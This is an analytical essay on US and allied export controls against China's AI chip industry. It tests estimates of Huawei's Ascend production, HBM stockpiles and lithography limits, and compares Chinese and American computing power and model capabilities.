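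China accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's revenue this year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the company's possible loss at up to $9 billion. That would be a fifth of revenue of $45 billion, so the estimate seems to count nearly all of ASML's business in China. The actual loss would probably be smaller. About two-thirds of the DUV machines ASML shipped in 2024 were non-immersion models, and the blanket ban would not cover sales of non-immersion machines to companies other than the five named. Licences might also preserve some of the servicing income.

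Other allied companies could gain from ASML's lost sales. Miller said on ChinaTalk that selling fewer lithography machines is bad for ASML but probably good for TSMC in the long run, because TSMC then faces less Chinese competition. But TSMC is Taiwanese, so its gain won't make the Dutch government feel better about ASML's loss.

People who doubt that bans speed up Chinese toolmaking usually point out that Beijing's 2014 plan for the chip industry came well before the controls on DUV machines. In an argument about sales of Nvidia chips, Heim called the development of a Chinese semiconductor industry "an existential priority" for Beijing. He also compared Nvidia to Volkswagen, which sold cars in China for years without stopping BYD. The same reasoning applies to chipmaking equipment.

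This reply shows that the controls did not create the ambition, but they may still have affected the pace. Heim himself said that Huawei had, in effect, learned from an earlier American policy that it would have to produce its own chips, and that there was "no going back". When a foundry can't buy from ASML, a Chinese supplier gets the order, along with the chance to test and improve its machines in a working factory.

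The market figures don't show how large this effect is. Two years after the first American equipment controls, Chinese companies accounted for 70 per cent of ASML's immersion sales, which suggests that they still had no good substitute for its lithography machines. They may also have been stockpiling because they expected further restrictions. China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen from over a third to a fifth. This isn't good evidence that Chinese machines have replaced ASML's, because the end of that stockpiling, the Dutch licences and growing demand elsewhere could each explain part of the fall.

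China is showing some signs of progress. SMIC has been testing an immersion machine designed for 28-nanometre chips, apparently a Chinese one, and AEI says SMIC is now using it for 7-nanometre chips. Testing a machine is still far from having a fleet that can run day and night at high yield. In etching and cleaning, Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC already sell machines to domestic factories, so ASML's warning is more convincing there. A ban on foreign etching machines would give these companies customers and might gain Washington little time.

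The MATCH Act is also meant to slow Chinese toolmakers. A March draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), names the lithography company SMEE along with Kingsemi and Hwatsing, and says that Chinese equipment makers should not benefit from American or allied technology or components. This is a reasonable answer to ASML, because a new lithography company needs lenses, lasers and precision parts as well as customers. But many of those parts come from Germany and Japan, so this control would also need allied cooperation.

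## Which chokepoint limits China's AI computing power most?

The machines already in Chinese factories can make more logic dies than Huawei can get high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for. In 2024 logic dies were scarcer, and Heim's emphasis shifted as that changed. In April 2025 he wrote mainly about the dies Huawei had obtained from TSMC. In August he talked about how few finished chips China could make, citing HBM supply and packaging yield among the reasons. Later estimates support him on HBM for 2025 and 2026, but they also project that the limit will move back to logic dies, and so to lithography, by about 2028.

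### Three million dies from TSMC

American rules bar TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei. In October 2024, reports revealed that TSMC had made them for a Chinese company acting on Huawei's behalf. Epoch AI identifies the company as Sophgo and puts the purchases at roughly $500 million. Heim blamed TSMC for failing to do basic checks on its customer.

Estimates of how many dies TSMC had made rose quickly. In February 2025, Heim and Lin wrote in their RAND article that it had made at least hundreds of thousands. American officials told CSIS the number was above 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. By April, Heim was using a figure of about 3 million, which he equated to about 1 million Nvidia H100s.

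That conversion is sound. Analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power relative to one H100 but don't account for memory or software. Based on the figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Huawei's older Ascend 910B, with one logic die, is worth 0.34 of an H100, and the two-die 910C is worth 0.77. Three million dies would therefore give Huawei about 1 million H100-equivalents as 910Bs or 1.15 million as 910Cs, before any losses in packaging.

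Heim also wrote that the TSMC dies far outnumbered even the highest estimates of smuggled chips, which he put in the tens of thousands. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has since estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The TSMC dies were probably still the bigger leak, but not by much.

### Counting dies and stacks

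Each of those dies needs four HBM stacks, because the 910B has one die and four stacks, and the 910C has two dies and eight stacks. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a figure of 2.9 million TSMC dies, which would need 11.6 million stacks. It counts 13 million stacks that China obtained from foreign suppliers, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Those stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, while the TSMC dies are enough for 1.45 million. With only TSMC's dies, Huawei would have run out of logic dies slightly before it ran out of memory.

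With SMIC's production included, Huawei would run short of memory rather than dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs. Huawei would then have 5.4 million dies, which need almost 22 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and about two in every five dies would have no memory.

SMIC could also expand its output of Ascend dies much faster than China could expand its output of HBM. Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. A wafer holds about 80 dies the size of the 910C's, so if 30 per cent of them work, 20,000 wafers a month would yield 5.8 million good dies a year. Those dies would need 23 million stacks of HBM, and Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about 2 million in 2026.

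Heim said in April 2025 that the stockpile would last for years, and in August that China was struggling to get HBM. The same arithmetic can test one remark against the other. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025 Huawei had built about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from this supply. If a fifth of the packages failed, it had used 7.6 million stacks and had 2.8 million left, enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026.

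So the stockpile lasted about two years. The February article's "for a while" was more accurate than "the next few years", but Huawei still had plenty left in August, when it was struggling to buy more. Most of the stock was also HBM2E, which is too slow for the new Ascend 950DT, so Huawei could have millions of stacks and still lack the memory for that chip.

### Was 200,000 chips the right figure?

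On ChinaTalk in August 2025, Heim said that quantity mattered much more than quality, comparing 200,000 Huawei Ascends that year with around 10 million American AI chips. The 200,000 figure came from the US government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used it, and Jeffrey Kessler of BIS repeated it to Congress that June, as Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported. Kessler gave it as a ceiling, saying capacity would be "at or below 200,000", according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*.

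The officials' figure was almost certainly too low. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put Huawei's 2025 production at 805,000 chips, including 653,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI puts it at 800,000. The estimates are not fully independent, since Epoch AI takes several inputs from SemiAnalysis. Officials may have left out chips built on TSMC dies, which would explain part of the difference.

The low figure is also hard to reconcile with HBM holding Huawei back. Building 200,000 910Cs takes 1.6 million HBM stacks, or 2 million if a fifth of the packages fail. Huawei's share of the stockpile would have lasted five years at that rate, so something else, such as yield, would have had to limit production in 2025. A memory shortage is much more plausible at 800,000 chips a year.

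The correction weakens Heim's argument about quantity but doesn't refute it. The American lead in number of chips is about 12 to 1 instead of 50 to 1. A million Nvidia H20s would have been slightly more than Huawei's own output, rather than five times that output, but they would still have had nearly twice the combined memory bandwidth of the 910Cs Huawei made that year.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, a figure it considered very aggressive and double the highest public estimate at the time. It calculated that Huawei would still produce only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. A fourfold error in Huawei's favour doesn't change the overall picture, because Nvidia's chips are much better and far more numerous.

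### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026. It estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would be enough for.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
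| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Together these Huawei chips have as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have as much as 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from IFP that Huawei produces 1 to 2 per cent as much as the United States.

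Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, and fewer than a million unless it got more foreign HBM. Their estimate that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips was close. Their main mistake was dismissing slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, because Huawei designed the 950PR around it. The 950PR accounts for half of Huawei's chips in 2026 and over 40 per cent of their computing power, but less than a third of their memory bandwidth.

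Even the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now look doubtful. Drawing on a Reuters report, Popa (2026) wrote in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that CXMT planned to start making HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, only at the end of 2026. Between 20 and 30 per cent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, so CXMT has to start two to four times as many chips to get the same number of working ones. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that in late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming the supplier. Freed and colleagues had guessed in AI Frontiers that China could make 7 million units in 2026, enough for 600,000 chips, a figure that now looks much too high.

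*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a trade through Hong Kong and in decoy processors, and reports that Huawei has also told some customers to find their own HBM. A company with enough memory wouldn't ask its customers to do this. If Huawei made none of the 240,000 chips, its output would be about 3.3 per cent of Nvidia's instead of 3.8, so the comparison doesn't depend on them.

### From memory back to lithography

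Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone, without the stockpile, smuggling or slower memory. It splits Nvidia's lead into two parts:

lead in computing power = lead in usable HBM × lead in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese factories, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia a lead in computing power of almost 200 to 1. Epoch AI expects CXMT to improve its yields and to increase the wafers it assigns to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 by the end of 2028. Nvidia's lead in HBM would then fall to 11 to 1 by 2028, but its lead in computing per gigabyte would grow to 9 to 1, so its overall lead would still be about 100 to 1.

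Extra memory becomes less useful to Huawei as this happens, because each gigabyte goes into a weaker chip than Nvidia's. Huawei could put more logic next to the same memory, but without EUV machines it can't do that by making transistors much smaller. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 per cent more transistors into the same area. Huawei would need bigger dies or more dies in each package, which would use more wafers and make defects more likely to ruin the product. At that point the scarce input is good logic silicon, and its supply depends on which lithography machines China has and how well it can maintain them.

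The timing of this shift is less certain than its direction. CXMT's low yields suggest that memory could remain the main limit beyond 2028, and even Epoch AI's forecast has an HBM lead of 11, slightly larger than the logic lead of 9. The logic figure also depends on how much memory Nvidia gives its Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but early reports put it at a terabyte, which is four times as much memory for the same computation.

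Nvidia's lead over Huawei's domestic production falls further when measured by memory bandwidth, from 71:1 in 2026 to 32:1 in 2028. Heim worries about China running models as well as training them, so more Chinese HBM would be a bigger problem for his preferred policy than it appears from the figures for arithmetic performance.

Huawei hopes to get around the lithography limit by bonding one logic die on top of another, but it does not plan to do this in an Ascend chip until 2030. Most of the bonding machines it needs are outside the export controls, but the obstacle is low yield. Epoch AI calculates that on a process where 70 per cent of small phone dies work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Each stack needs two working dies, so if Huawei paired them without testing them first, fewer than 2 per cent of the stacks would work.

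CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) finds several hard bottlenecks, especially in lithography equipment and memory. It puts China three to five years behind TSMC in logic and three to four years behind the leaders in memory. Loosening one control would therefore help China less than loosening both. Epoch AI tests this with an implausible case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would still be only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

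### Chips that China does not have to make

Huawei's production supplies only part of the computing power that Chinese companies use. Heim's April 2025 article says the United States has roughly ten times as much as China, but its chart shows the United States with 77 per cent of the total and China with 12 per cent, a ratio of about 6.4. The article doesn't explain the discrepancy.

ChinaTalk's later count makes both figures look reasonable. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). Of these, about 900,000 are Chinese-made, 460,000 were legally imported, 450,000 were smuggled and just over a million are in foreign data centres. Epoch AI's world total was 20 million. If all the rest counts as American, which is generous, the American lead is about 6 to 1, or 10 to 1 if the chips China rents abroad also count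 as American.

A companion article from ChinaTalk also estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on how much computing Chinese companies need to train and serve their models. It calculates a minimum need of 558,000 and assumes that only 20 per cent of the whole fleet is in use. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the total depends on that assumption. If 30 per cent were in use, the estimate would fall below 1.9 million.

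Rented chips are the largest single source in ChinaTalk's count, and controls on HBM and lithography don't affect them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise the American lead in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. China's own production matters more by 2030, when the lead under the same strict enforcement would be 17:1 if that production grows slowly and 5:1 if it grows quickly. For the next year or so, Washington can probably reduce China's computing power most by acting against chip rental and smuggling, while HBM and lithography determine how quickly Chinese factories can replace those chips.

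### Do efficient models defeat the controls?

Chinese models are not far behind American ones, despite China's shortage of computing power. In April 2025 Heim wrote that they would probably match American models that year, and he compared computing power to factory equipment. A company with one production line can build an excellent car, but it can't build many cars, try out many designs or spread its costs over a large volume. American companies use only a fraction of their chips to train their best models, so a Chinese company can keep up by concentrating its smaller supply on one training run. The shortage should instead limit the number of companies at the frontier, the experiments they run and the users they serve.

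In February, Heim and Lin had answered the related claim that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient. They argued that algorithms improve everywhere, halving the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, and that a company with more chips can use the same discoveries to achieve more. They added that if scarcity produced better research, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field. They also noted that DeepSeek had bought 10,000 A100s before the controls and trained its V3 model on H800s, which the first rules had allowed.

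By December 2026 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available American ones, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). So Heim was slightly too pessimistic about the American lead in models, but he was right that a large lead in chips would not produce a similarly large lead in models. Some of China's progress may also come from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale.

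Critics can use the same facts against Heim. If a sixfold disadvantage in computing power sets China back three months, the controls do very little to delay the capabilities that worry Washington most. The shortage has not obviously reduced the number of serious competitors either, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all release strong models. Chinese suppliers are on track to take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, according to TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026). TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether more SMIC capacity, smaller dies and advanced packaging could make up for older lithography. Epoch AI adds that Chinese labs forced to use Huawei's Ascend chips will find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them, much as American labs have done for Nvidia.

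The software point seems to me the strongest of these, because better software would improve every Ascend already in use.

The market share is weaker evidence, because with most foreign chips shut out, Chinese suppliers can have 90 per cent of the market and still make too few chips to meet demand.

A writer who visited several Chinese AI companies concluded in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* that compute shortages are holding them back. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to Epoch AI, and it went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware.

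Heim also thought the controls might begin to affect individual training runs as these grow. He wrote that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 910Cs, nearly half of all the 910Cs Huawei made in 2025. He described AI systems as "virtual employees", whose number depends on how many chips a country has to run them. If these systems start doing much of the research on the next models, a country with six times the chips can use far more of them for that research, and a three-month gap may widen.
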